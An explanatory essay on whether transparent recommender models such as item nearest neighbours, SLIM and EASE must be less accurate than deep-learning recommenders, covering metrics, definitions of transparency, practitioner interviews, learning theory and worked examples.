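# Whether transparent recommender systems must be less accurate than deep-learning ones

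## Recommender models and what accuracy and transparency mean

A recommender system is software that ranks items for a user by predicted interest. Streaming services use recommenders to fill the home page, shops to suggest a next purchase, and social networks to order the feed. *Deep Learning based Recommender System* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) cites neural-network recommenders at YouTube, Google Play and Yahoo News. A person cannot follow the steps by which such a deep recommender turns its input into a score. Engineers who want a more readable model often expect it to be less accurate. Checking that expectation requires knowing what the models calculate and being careful with the words "accurate" and "transparent", because people use each to mean several different things.

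### From a table of clicks to a score

Most recommenders start from an interaction matrix, a table with a row per user and a column per item. Here is a tiny one, where 1 means that the person watched the film:

| | *Alien* | *Blade Runner* | *Notting Hill* | *Amélie* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | | |
| Ben | 1 | | | |
| Chloe | | | 1 | 1 |
| Dev | | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The cells can hold star ratings instead (explicit feedback), but clicks, views and purchases (implicit feedback) are easier to collect. Nearly every cell in a real matrix is blank, and a blank is ambiguous. Ben may dislike *Blade Runner*, or he may never have come across it.

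Collaborative filtering makes recommendations from this matrix alone, using patterns across many users. Ana watched both *Alien* and *Blade Runner*, and Ben watched *Alien*, so *Blade Runner* is a reasonable guess for Ben. Linear item-to-item models make such guesses directly, using a learned weight for how much watching one film adds to the score of another. Content-based recommenders instead compare item descriptions, such as genre, price or text, and hybrid systems combine the two approaches.

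Matrix factorization takes a less direct route. It gives every user and every item an embedding, which is a learned list of numbers, and scores a pair by the dot product of the two lists. For a user embedding *p* and an item embedding *q*, each with *d* numbers:

score = *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + … + *p*<sub>d</sub>*q*<sub>d</sub>

Suppose *d* is 2, Ben's embedding is (0.9, 0.1), *Blade Runner*'s is (0.8, 0.3), and *Notting Hill*'s is (0.1, 0.9). *Blade Runner* scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75 and *Notting Hill* scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the system recommends *Blade Runner* to Ben. A training algorithm learns these embeddings by adjusting them over many passes until the marked cells score high and a random sample of the blank ones scores low.

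Nobody assigns a meaning to the numbers. In the toy case, one might guess that the first tracks science fiction and the second romance. Real embeddings are longer. Rendle, Krichene and colleagues (2020) tried lengths from 16 to 192 in *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited*. In *Explainable Recommendation*, a survey of the field, Zhang and Chen (2020) observe that such factors have no intuitive meaning, which makes it hard to tell why one item ranked above another. So matrix factorization is simple but not transparent, because anyone can check the multiplication and still not know why the model recommended the film to Ben.

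Neural collaborative filtering, a 2017 design, replaces the dot product with a small neural network. It joins the two embeddings end to end and passes them through several layers. Each layer computes *σ*(*Wx* + *b*), which means it multiplies its input *x* by a matrix of learned weights *W*, adds learned constants *b*, and applies a non-linear function *σ*. The non-linearity makes the score hard for a person to interpret, because the effect of one number depends on all the others, whereas in a dot product each pair of numbers adds a separate amount. The argument for the design was that it should do at least as well as the dot product, because such a network can approximate any continuous function, including the dot product. But a network that can represent a function won't necessarily learn it from a given amount of data. Deep networks can also be used earlier in the calculation, to produce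 the user's embedding from a lot of other information, with an ordinary dot product as the last step.

An autoencoder works on a user's whole row at once. An encoder network compresses the row into a short code, and a decoder network rebuilds the full row from the code. The code is too short to store every row exactly, so training favours regularities that many users share, and the rebuilt row has scores in the cells that were blank. The highest of those become the recommendations. Liang, Hoffman and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders for Collaborative Filtering*, introduced a well-known version in which the encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each number in the code, rather than a single value. The decoder *f* then turns a code *z* drawn from that range into a probability for each item, softmax(*f*(*z*)), where softmax rescales the scores into positive numbers that sum to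 1. *RecVAE* (2019), a later variant, includes the helpful remark that classical collaborative filtering fits the same scheme with a linear *f*. What the deep version adds is the freedom to bend. (A sparse autoencoder also rebuilds its input, but researchers use it to look for readable features inside an embedding.)

Other deep recommenders also use the order of events in a user's history. A common example is SASRec, which predicts the next item with a transformer, the architecture behind large language models.

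### The stages of an industrial system

A large platform doesn't have the computing power to run its best model on every item for every visit. *OneTrans-V2* (2026), from ByteDance's e-commerce recommendation team, describes the usual solution, a cascade of stages. Retrieval selects thousands of candidates from a catalogue of around a billion items. A lightweight pre-ranking model cuts them to hundreds, and a heavier ranking model orders those using richer information, all within a few hundred milliseconds. Many systems then re-rank the result. *E2E-GRec* (2025) lists diversity, fairness and monetization among the aims of this last step, and Google's *Recommendation systems overview* adds freshness.

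A transparent ranker therefore does not make the whole system transparent. Suppose a shop replaces its ranking model with a short formula anyone can read. The formula explains why kettle A scores above kettle B. It does not explain why kettle C is missing, which an embedding-based retrieval model may have dropped before the formula ran, or why kettle B still appears first after the re-ranker promoted it for its profit margin. Retrieval also limits accuracy, since no ranker can recommend an item it never receives. *GRank* (2025) states that the quality of the retrieved set "dictates the upper bound" of the whole system. The accuracy gap between two rankers compared on the same candidates may therefore be smaller or larger than it would be on the full catalogue.

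Some newer designs combine the stages in one model. OneRec replaces the cascade with a single generative model. OneTrans-V2 keeps the stages but runs them as tasks of one transformer, which encodes the user's history once and reuses the result at each stage. An engineer who wanted a readable ranker in such a system would have to take ranking out of the shared model, and would lose some of the efficiency that justified combining the stages.

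### Measuring accuracy

Offline accuracy is a model's accuracy on recorded behaviour that researchers held out from training. In one common set-up, which Rendle and colleagues followed, researchers hide each user's last item, mix it with 100 random items, and have the model rank all 101. The hit ratio at 10 is the share of users whose hidden item ranks in the top ten. This ratio depends heavily on the set-up. On MovieLens 1M, a standard set of film ratings, giving every user the same list sorted by popularity achieves a hit ratio of 0.45 in this set-up. The ratio would be far lower if the hidden film were ranked against the whole catalogue instead of 100 random films.

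The hit ratio doesn't depend on where in the top ten the item lands, but normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) does. Each relevant item adds 1/log₂(rank + 1), which is 1 at rank 1, 0.631 at rank 2 and 0.5 at rank 3. The sum is the discounted cumulative gain (DCG). Dividing it by the DCG of the best possible order gives a score from 0 to 1.

If the relevant items in a three-item list are at ranks 1 and 3, the list's DCG is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The ideal order would put them at ranks 1 and 2, for a DCG of 1 + 0.631 = 1.631. The NDCG is therefore 1.5/1.631, or 0.92. If the relevant items were at ranks 2 and 3, it would be 0.69. NDCG@10 counts only the first ten ranks.

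AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant item scores above a randomly chosen irrelevant one. The list with an NDCG of 0.92 has two such pairs. The relevant item at rank 1 scores above the irrelevant item at rank 2, but the relevant item at rank 3 scores below it. The AUC is therefore 0.5, the same as random guessing. The two measures can disagree on longer lists too, because NDCG gives more weight to the top ranks, while AUC weights all pairs equally.

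When researchers compute either metric offline, a good suggestion that the user never saw counts as a mistake, because people can only click on what an earlier system showed them. An A/B test avoids this by randomly assigning live users to one of two versions of the system and comparing what the two groups do. Companies usually compare a business quantity. ByteDance's headline figure for *OneTrans-V2*, for example, is a 9.74% rise in gross merchandise value, the total value of goods sold. Such figures cannot be converted into NDCG differences, and outsiders cannot rerun the experiments.

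### Three things people call transparency

In the most demanding sense, a model is transparent if a person could take its input and parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls this simulatability. "Reasonable" is vague, but human patience limits how long it can be. A model's type does very little to determine whether it meets this standard. Lipton argues that a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of readable models, caps the depth of its standard decision trees so that they still qualify.

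A person can follow one recommendation without understanding the whole model. A decision tree may have thousands of branches, but each prediction uses only the short path from the root to one leaf. A linear item-to-item model for 20,000 films has up to 400 million weights, too many for anyone to read, but one film's score for a user who has watched thirty others is a sum of at most thirty of them. The parts must also mean something to a person, a requirement Lipton calls decomposability. Matrix factorization fails it because the terms in its sum, even when there are few, stand for unnamed factors.

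In the weakest sense, a recommender is transparent if it gives users a reason, such as "because you watched *Alien*". A company can attach a line like that to any model. The law sometimes requires something similar for the service as a whole. Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act, as given in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, is headed "Recommender system transparency". It obliges online platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, which they can do while still using a deep model.

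Open code provides another kind of transparency. In January 2026, the social network X published the code behind its feed. PPC Land reported that the feed ranks posts with a transformer adapted from the language model Grok-1. Engineers can inspect how the system fits together, but they still cannot trace how the transformer gets from a user's history to a post's score.

For the purpose of comparing accuracy, a model counts as transparent if a person can follow its calculation from input to score without a second model to explain it. This definition includes large linear models, as long as each individual score remains readable, and excludes models that only provide reasons alongside their scores.

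### Faithful and persuasive explanations

When a model is opaque, engineers can add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the trained model has given its output. Zhang and Chen compare this to the way people sometimes decide first and find their reasons later. The comparison is apt because the explanation is not guaranteed to reflect how the model actually produced the output.

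Faithfulness (some authors write "fidelity") is the degree to which an explanation states what actually produced the recommendation. Barkan, Schein and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration*, measured it by deletion. Suppose that a model recommends *The Lion King* and the explanation names three films in the user's history as the cause. The researchers remove those three films from the history and run the model again. If the score for *The Lion King* falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the films mattered; if it hardly moves, the explanation named the wrong ones. (Their tables report an "AUC" too, but it averages the model's scores as films leave or enter the history, and has nothing to do with the ranking AUC above.)

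Persuasiveness is how well an explanation gets the user to choose the item, and it does not require the explanation to match how the model works. Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022), in *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems*, give the example of an explanation that highlights whatever features promote sales instead of accurately describing the model. Balog and Radlinski (2020), in *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality*, similarly distinguish an explanation, which is an honest account of the mechanism, from a justification, which is a plausible reason that may be unconnected to it. They treat transparency and persuasiveness as two of seven goals an explanation can serve, along with trust, satisfaction, effectiveness, efficiency and scrutability (letting users tell the system that it is wrong). They measured all seven by asking people, which is a sensible way to find out whether an explanation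 helps or appeals, but a user who cannot see the mechanism cannot tell whether the explanation describes it.

Fluent text makes the problem easy to miss. *FIRE* (2025) collects explanations that language-generating recommenders produced for Amazon products, including "this is a great movie", which could apply to any film and contains no information about the model. An explanation can still be both persuasive and faithful. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes explanations meant to influence choices but tied to the recommender's own matching logic and to verified facts about the items. A transparent model does not guarantee faithful explanations, since a shop can use a readable formula and still print "popular this week" under every product.

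### The accuracy gap

The accuracy gap is the score of the best deep model minus the score of the best transparent model on the same data, inputs and metric. A positive gap means that the best transparent model is less accurate than the best deep one. The gap has a value only when the data, inputs and metric are all fixed, and changing any one of them can change its sign.

The ranking of models can change with the choice of data alone. Grishina, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies*, ran 14 algorithms on 89 datasets and ranked them by how often each beat the others on NDCG@10. On the 20 datasets where the order of events carried the most information, SASRec came first and EASEr, a linear item-to-item model, came fifth. On the 20 where order carried the least, EASEr came fourth and overtook SASRec, which came tenth, but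 first place went to LightGCN, a graph-based model whose embeddings are no more readable than those of matrix factorization. The ranking counts wins, not margins, so it doesn't measure the size of any accuracy gap. The results do show, however, that no single answer holds for all data. *On the Generalizability and Predictability of Recommender Systems* (2022) reports a similar finding across 85 datasets, where most algorithms reached the top three on at least one dataset and ranked poorly on another.

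A model can score higher than another because it has more information. If the deep model gets timestamps, review text and photographs while the other model gets only the interaction matrix, the difference in their scores reflects both the network and the extra data. Grishina and colleagues tested the contribution of one input by shuffling the timestamps in the sequential datasets and retraining every model. The sequential models lost their advantage.

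Which model is more accurate can depend on the metric. Rendle and colleagues reprint the results of a retest on data from the image-sharing site Pinterest that includes the neural collaborative filter and SLIM, another linear item-to-item model. With the same users, held-out items and inputs, the neural model has the higher hit ratio at 10 (0.8777 to 0.8679), but SLIM has the higher NDCG@10 (0.5601 to 0.5576).

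The comparison also depends on what "transparent" means, because the definition determines which models qualify. If a person must be able to keep the whole model in mind at once, the transparent model might have to be as simple as a list of ten rules, and it would probably be much less accurate than a deep-learning one. SLIM qualifies if a person only needs to follow how the model produced a single recommendation, and its accuracy on the Pinterest data differs from the deep-learning model's by less than 0.01 on either metric.

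## Why practitioners expect transparency to cost accuracy

Few researchers have asked the people who build recommenders why they keep deep models. *Practitioners Versus Users* (Chen, Piao and colleagues, 2022) covered the question in a wider study of what people want from a recommender, including accuracy, privacy and fairness. In April and May 2021, the researchers interviewed six algorithm engineers, two product managers and two software architects from a Chinese online-to-offline commerce platform, where people choose restaurants and other local services from recommended lists. They also interviewed 20 users aged 20 to 40. The interviews lasted 30 to 75 minutes and were semi-structured, with a list of topics and room to follow up on answers. The researchers asked practitioners how they understood and supported each value, and users how well the current recommenders did.

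### What engineers and users told interviewers

One algorithm engineer, identified as P4, expressed the usual expectation: "Replacing deep black boxes with transparent models is trading accuracy for transparency". P4 thought this would harm users' experience to some extent, but the published remark includes no figure, dataset or metric. P4 also called accuracy the most important indicator because it is directly linked to commercial benefits. To get a live test on the platform, a new model needed a good enough AUC on recorded data, and it then had to do well on click-through and purchase rates. An engineer who wanted to release a transparent model would have had to defend any drop in those numbers.

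Two other engineers raised objections unrelated to accuracy. P6 worried that if the company disclosed how its system worked, competitors would "design ways to beat us". P5 thought that explaining every stage of the system would put an extra mental load on users. Both objections are about what a company tells outsiders, so a company could still use a transparent ranker to help its own engineers find faults while keeping the formula secret and showing users nothing new. The COMPAS score, which US courts use to predict reoffending, may be an example of an interpretable model kept secret. The computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concludes from its documentation that it would be interpretable if its owner published it.

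Rudin also replies to the related argument that models should be kept secret because people will game published ones. She argues that if a score measures quality well, the way to raise it is to improve quality, so gaming is a sign of a badly designed score. This is less reassuring for a platform like the one Chen and colleagues studied, whose recommender used customer ratings as an input. One user described shopkeepers offering a bottle of water or a kebab in return for a positive review. With a published formula, those shopkeepers could work out how much a review counted.

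Most of the users weren't concerned about the lack of transparency. U12 said the recommendations weren't high-stakes and a precise list was enough. Users who wanted more transparency wanted it about particular things. U14 wanted to know which personal data the system used, such as location, but didn't care how the algorithm worked. U7 wanted bad recommendations explained, to tell whether they resulted from incompetence or were deliberate, for profit. A privacy notice could satisfy U14, while U7's request is closer to what a transparent model provides. The platform already attached short reasons to items, such as "delicious and hygienic for eating", which practitioners hoped would increase trust. Some users had never noticed these reasons, and others found them too vague to be useful.

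The users also gave some reason to doubt that a slightly less accurate model would harm their experience. U5 said it didn't matter if a wanted item moved up or down a little. Some users distrusted the top positions and skipped them. A small loss of accuracy might still reduce a platform's total purchases, even if no individual user noticed it.

Ten interviews on one platform can show that some engineers hold this belief, but not how common it is. Chen and colleagues chose this type of platform partly because some of their team already worked with its practitioners. The platform's recommendations are mostly about everyday purchases. P4 was also making a prediction, as the researchers do not report that the platform had tried a transparent replacement.

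More recent interviews suggest that many teams never get as far as comparing the two kinds of model. Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, conducted 15 interviews with engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations, including the BBC, *Der Spiegel* and the *LA Times*. Seven of the nine personalised their news in some way, but even there explainability was rarely a priority, usually because day-to-day operations came first. A transparent model would not always have to replace a complicated one. One interviewee reported "really good success" with a non-personalised method that shows popular articles to more people, and another's organisation had bought a largely content-based system. The listed interview questions cover models, debugging and explanation tools, but not how much accuracy a transparent model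 would lose. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025) doesn't cover this either. It draws on interviews with 11 recommender practitioners at seven big technology companies, but the interviews date from 2022 and are about fairness.

Convenience may also favour deep models. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in any area of machine learning. When asked why they had picked an explanation method, 52.9% cited ease of implementation or good documentation, and only 29.4% cited rigorous research behind it. Rudin makes a similar point about models, arguing that researchers now learn deep learning rather than interpretable methods and that the standard toolkits do little to support interpretable ones. If recommender engineers also choose models for convenience, they will often choose a deep one without having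 tested a good transparent one.

### The subset argument

There is also a mathematical reason to expect transparency to cost accuracy. Transparent models are a subset of all models, so the best transparent model cannot beat the best model of any kind. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, set this out formally for classifiers. Let *H* be the set of models that a training algorithm may choose from, and let *T* be the models in *H* that a person judges to be interpretable. The risk of a model is its probability of making a mistake on new data. Then:

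lowest risk in *H* ≤ lowest risk in *T*

This is true because every model in *T* is also in *H*. The same reasoning works for any definition of "interpretable" and for ranking errors such as 1 − NDCG.

But the inequality compares the best model in each set, while an engineer has only the model that a training algorithm found using limited data. Dziugaite and colleagues split the risk of that model into two parts. The approximation error is the risk of the best model in the set. The estimation error is the additional risk from ending up with a worse model because the training data are an imperfect sample. The subset argument covers only approximation error. Restricting the set can never reduce approximation error, but it can reduce estimation error, because a smaller set has fewer models that fit the training data by luck.

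Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | All models | Transparent models |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | 10% | 12% |
| Estimation error with little data | 8% | 3% |
| **Total risk with little data** | **18%** | **15%** |
| Estimation error with a lot of data | 1% | 0.5% |
| **Total risk with a lot of data** | **11%** | **12.5%** |

The transparent model is more accurate when data are scarce, and the unrestricted one is more accurate when they are plentiful.

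Statistical learning theory gives a limit on how large the estimation error can be. Suppose the algorithm picks whichever model makes the fewest mistakes on *m* training examples. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, its estimation error is at most a constant times

√((*d* + log(1/*δ*)) / *m*)

where *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of models is. (It is the largest number of examples that the models can label in every possible way.) A smaller *d* lowers the limit, and so does a larger *m*: four times as much data halves it. With enough data the estimation error becomes negligible for both sets, and the approximation error decides which is more accurate.

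This is only an upper limit, and flexible models can do much better. A neural network with an enormous VC dimension may have a low effective capacity on the data it receives, in which case restricting the set wouldn't help much. Dziugaite and colleagues add that if the larger set contains a nearly perfect model, its estimation error may shrink in proportion to 1/*m* rather than 1/√*m*. That could eliminate the smaller set's advantage even when data are fairly scarce.

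In *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) built logical rules into a small neural network to steer what it learned, then tested it on predicting incomes from census records and on finding certain boundaries in DNA sequences. When they trained the network on 70% of the data, correct rules raised its accuracy by 0.33 percentage points on incomes and 0.28 points on DNA. When they trained it on only 30%, correct rules raised accuracy by 1.45 and 1.42 points. Wrong rules lowered accuracy by 1.39 and 1.95 points, even with the larger training set. This suggests that a well-chosen constraint helps most when data are scarce, but the constrained model was still a neural network, so the experiment isn't evidence that transparent models are more accurate.

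Most cells of a recommender's interaction matrix are blank, so a flexible model can easily fit chance patterns in the histories of people who have clicked on only a few items. But a large platform records an enormous number of clicks in total, which makes it easier to train a flexible model well. Under the theory, the more accurate model may therefore be different for a small shop than for a large video service.

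When engineers compare two particular models, the subset argument also requires that the transparent model belong to the set from which the algorithm chose the deep one, and often it doesn't. For example, an autoencoder with a 200-number code can't in practice reproduce every table of weights for a linear item-to-item model of 20,000 films. Even if a network could represent the simpler model, training might not find it, as with neural collaborative filtering and the dot product.

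Finding a model can be harder when it has to be readable, though. Suppose an engineer wants a rule of the form "recommend if (A and B) or (C and not D) or (E and F)". Even if a perfect rule of this kind exists, no known algorithm can reliably find it in a reasonable time when there are many possible conditions. Dziugaite and colleagues cite a proof that no such algorithm exists unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. The problem becomes easy if the algorithm can rewrite the rule as a list of requirements, each satisfied by any one of three conditions. But with 30 yes/no inputs, there are (2 × 30)³ = 216,000 possible requirements, so the list may be too long to read. An engineer who gives up on the short rule could therefore measure an accuracy gap even though an equally accurate transparent model exists.

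### Rudin's case that the trade-off is often a myth

Rudin calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Her main claim is that neural networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules when the data is structured, properly prepared and has meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of previous loans. She criticises a well-known chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, which shows accuracy falling smoothly as models get easier to explain. The chart isn't based on data, and its axes have no units.

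She gives several examples of simple models doing well. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules using age, sex and prior offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring competition asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but interpretable models performed equally well.

In Rudin's work on New York's electrical grid, the algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. But being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data and correct false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. The subset argument leaves out this benefit because it assumes that the data stay the same. A shop's engineers might similarly notice that buying a kettle raises the scores of other kettles, and change how the recommender handles purchases that people rarely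 repeat.

Rudin also has a general reason for expecting accurate interpretable models to exist, which she calls the Rashomon set argument. The Rashomon set is every model whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. Many different models often fit a finite dataset about equally well, so the set may be large. If it is large and varied, it probably contains some models that simpler functions can closely approximate. Those functions would then be accurate enough to be in the set too, and some may be interpretable.

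The conclusion depends on how much loss of accuracy is acceptable. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), an analysis of machine-learning trade-offs, similarly says that the conflict arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable. If the best deep recommender has an NDCG@10 of 0.400 and the best transparent one has 0.396, there is no trade-off when a loss of 0.005 is acceptable, but there is one when the limit is 0.001. A small charity might not care about the difference of 0.004, whereas a platform with hundreds of millions of customers might make a lot of money from it. The argument's conclusion is also only probable, and Rudin acknowledges that a good interpretable model may be hard to find even when one exists.

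Rudin largely limits her argument to high-stakes decisions, where she thinks avoiding a flawed model justifies extra work by analysts. That work is harder to justify for film recommendations. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which also argues for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions, counts online advertising among the low-stakes problems for which the field of machine learning developed. Recommender data also only partly fit Rudin's description of structured data. A column of the interaction matrix has an obvious meaning, such as "watched *Alien*", but there may be tens of thousands of columns, and photographs and review text have no ready-made features.

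Other people who favour interpretable models accept that they are sometimes less accurate. Babic and Cohen (2023), in a law-review article, prefer such models to explanations of black boxes, which they call "fool's gold", but think users should openly acknowledge the loss of performance. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, write that many modern models, including large language models, have no known interpretable-by-design version. In an older comparison of 16 drug-discovery tasks, summarised by Garouani and colleagues, the best transparent method trailed random forests (collections of many decision trees) by an average of less than 5% in accuracy and about 0.1 in AUC. A laboratory that needs to understand its predictions may accept that gap, but an AUC loss of that size would make it much harder for a model to pass the tests at P4's company.

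### An experiment on accuracy and understanding

Both sides usually assume that linear models and small decision trees are easier to understand than black boxes. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It’s Just Not That Simple*, tested this as well as measuring accuracy. They used records of 1,044 Portuguese students to predict who would fail, and 21,613 house sales in King County, Washington, to predict which houses would sell for at least $645,000. For each task they trained three black-box models, all made of many decision trees, and four interpretable models: a decision tree, two linear regressions and a logistic regression. The best scores were:

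| | Best black box | Best interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Students, accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Students, precision at 25% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Houses, accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Houses, precision at 25% | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Precision at 25% is the share of correct predictions among the quarter of cases that the model ranks highest. The researchers used it because they assumed that a school could tutor only a quarter of its students and tax assessors could visit only a quarter of the houses. The housing result is especially relevant to recommenders because people mostly see the top of a ranking. Two models can be almost equally accurate overall and still differ by 0.07 in precision at 25%. But this result comes from only one dataset, and the student data show no gap on the same measure.

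The researchers then recruited 168 people who worked in education for the student task and 168 from the property industry for the housing task. Each person used one black box and one interpretable model, in random order. Everyone saw which features mattered most to the model overall. Depending on the model, some also saw a tree diagram, a linear formula or a chart from SHAP, a post-hoc method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Participants predicted the model's output for a particular student or house, then named the feature most important to the model.

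Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between black-box and interpretable models on either task. Participants rated the interpretable models as more confusing. Many of those who saw a tree diagram chose the feature at the top or at one of the ends as the most important, despite being given information that showed otherwise. These results suggest that publishing a readable model isn't enough to make people understand it. They also fit with the users on the Chinese platform who wanted less detail about the algorithm.

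However, people can predict a model's output without being able to follow its calculation. Someone can learn that the model will probably predict "fail" for a student with poor past grades, but still be unable to work out why it misjudged an unusual student. An engineer looking for a fault needs to be able to explain such errors. The feature task was also flawed, as Bell and colleagues acknowledge, because it showed people one student or house but asked about the model as a whole, and some answered about the individual case. The participants had no real students or houses at stake, and the experiment included neither neural networks nor recommenders.

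Zhang and Chen write that explainability and accuracy can conflict in recommenders, since designers may have to choose between a simple model and a complex one, but that they don't have to conflict. They suggest that deep learning can help produce recommenders that are both accurate and explainable. This is easier under their definition of explainability than under a strict one, because theirs also allows post-hoc explanations. Adding those leaves a deep recommender's accuracy unchanged, but P4 was talking about replacing the deep model. Zhang and Chen also mention, and then set aside, a dispute about whether deep models have really improved recommendations. If they haven't on a given dataset, a company using that data would have no accuracy gain to give up.

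## Linear models that score items from a user's past items

Linear item-to-item models are the main transparent rivals to deep recommenders on click data. Each holds a table of weights, with one number for every ordered pair of items. If *B*<sub>ij</sub> is the weight from item *i* to item *j*, then

score of *j* = the sum of *B*<sub>ij</sub> over every item *i* in the user's history

Item nearest neighbours, SLIM and EASE all use this formula. They differ in how they set the weights, which affects their accuracy and how easy it is to explain where a weight came from.

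### Weights from counting

Suppose a shop sells three items, A, B and C, and has four customers, who bought {A, B}, {A, B}, {B, C} and {A}. Item nearest neighbours sets each weight by counting how often two items occur together. The usual formula is cosine similarity. If *n*(*i*) customers bought item *i* and *n*(*i*, *j*) bought both items, then

similarity = *n*(*i*, *j*) / √(*n*(*i*) × *n*(*j*))

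The similarity of B and C is 1/√(3 × 1) = 0.577, and the similarity of A and C is 0 because nobody bought both. For a customer who bought A and B, C therefore scores 0.577, all of it from B. A common alternative to this similarity is the share of the past item's buyers who also bought the new item, which is 1/3 when B is the past item and C is the new one.

Engineers usually keep only each item's *k* strongest weights and set the rest to zero. This was originally for speed, but Daniëls, De Pauw and Goethals (2026) note in *Theoretically Sound Item Similarity Measures for Recommender Systems* that a small *k* can also improve accuracy. They also describe cosine similarity as a heuristic that people often choose because others have used it, despite its known popularity bias.

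Counting pairs one at a time also ignores overlap between past items. If someone owns five volumes of a series, the method counts nearly the same evidence five times. In the toy shop, C scores 0.577 for a customer who bought only B and for a customer who bought both A and B, even though neither of the customers who bought A and B also bought C.

### Weights from regression

SLIM, a design from 2011, learns the weights instead. It predicts each column of the interaction matrix from all the other columns, so a past item gets a weight only for what it adds to the rest. Training minimises the squared prediction error without allowing negative weights. An item also can't have a weight to itself, since it would then predict itself perfectly and the model would learn nothing. A penalty on absolute size pushes most weights to exactly zero, which makes the table sparse.

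Steck (2019), in *Embarrassingly Shallow Autoencoders for Sparse Data*, dropped the last two restrictions. The resulting model, EASE (the EASEr of Grishina and colleagues' rankings), is an autoencoder with no hidden layer, since it rebuilds a user's row directly from that row. With *X* as the interaction matrix and *B* as the table of weights, it solves:

minimise ‖*X* − *XB*‖² + *λ*‖*B*‖², with *B*<sub>jj</sub> = 0 for every item *j*

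Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The first term is the error in rebuilding the matrix. The second penalises large weights, and *λ* sets how strongly.

This problem has an exact solution. Let *G* = *X*ᵀ*X*, the table of how many users have each pair of items, and let *P* be the inverse of (*G* + *λI*), where *I* is the identity matrix. Setting the derivative to zero, with one extra unknown per item to enforce the zero diagonal, gives *B* = *I* − *PD*, where *D* is a diagonal matrix that collects those unknowns. The diagonal of *B* is zero only if *D*<sub>jj</sub> = 1/*P*<sub>jj</sub>, which leaves

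*B*<sub>ij</sub> = −*P*<sub>ij</sub> / *P*<sub>jj</sub> for every *i* ≠ *j*

For the toy shop with *λ* = 1, the two matrices are as follows, with rows and columns in the order A, B, C:

```
   G + I                 P
 4   2   0       0.35  −0.20   0.10
 2   4   1      −0.20   0.40  −0.20
 0   1   2       0.10  −0.20   0.60
```

The weight from A to C is −0.10/0.60 = −0.167, and the weight from B to C is 0.20/0.60 = 0.333. For a customer who has A and B, C gets a score of −1/6 + 1/3 = 1/6, or 0.167. For a customer who has only B, it gets 0.333. Unlike cosine similarity, the model captures the fact that among buyers of B, those who also have A are less likely to buy C.

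Each past item's share of the score is its weight, so the shares don't have to be estimated. B added 0.333 and A subtracted 0.167. Deleting A from the history raises the score by exactly 0.167, so these shares pass the deletion test for faithfulness by construction. Post-hoc methods for deep models can only try to approximate this.

### Can anyone understand a billion weights?

EASE has about *n*² weights for a catalogue of *n* items. The Million Song Data, one of Steck's datasets, has 41,140 songs, which means about 1.7 billion weights. EASE still counts as transparent because checking a score takes only the weights from the user's past items. For a user with a thousand past items, though, the score would be a long sum of mostly small numbers.

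Anyone can follow how either model turns a user's history into scores, but it is harder to explain why an EASE weight has the value it does. Suppose a fifth customer buys only B. Retraining EASE changes the A-to-C weight from −0.167 to −0.125, because every entry of *P* depends on the whole of *G*. The cosine similarity of A and C stays at 0. An engineer can justify a nearest-neighbour weight with three counts, but needs the entire co-occurrence table to justify an EASE weight.

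The signs are also easy to misread. Steck found that about 60% of the weights were negative on every dataset he tried. Spišák, Bartyzal and colleagues (2024), in *On interpretability of linear autoencoders*, found that a weight's size indicates how related two items are, whatever its sign, according to a summary by Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Generalizing Linear Autoencoder Recommenders with Decoupled Expected Quadratic Loss*. The items then form a directed graph, in which the weight from *i* to *j* can differ from the weight from *j* to *i*. A negative weight need not mean that people who like one item dislike the other. In the toy shop, A and C have a negative weight because both are connected to B.

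For the customer with A and B, the familiar explanation "because you bought B" is true but leaves out that A halved the score. A shop that shows only the positive weights explains the model only partly, even though it could show all the weights.

*Discovering Topics from Linear Autoencoders* (Srisoparp and Ponnoprat, 2026) describes a way to summarise the whole table of weights. It uses TEA, a variant of EASE that reduces the influence of very active users and can do the same for popular items. An algorithm then finds the main patterns in the weights and lists the items that belong most strongly to each. The method needs no item descriptions or second trained model. On MovieLens 1M it found 18 topics, including groups that the researchers label Disney animation, Clint Eastwood westerns and 1990s horror.

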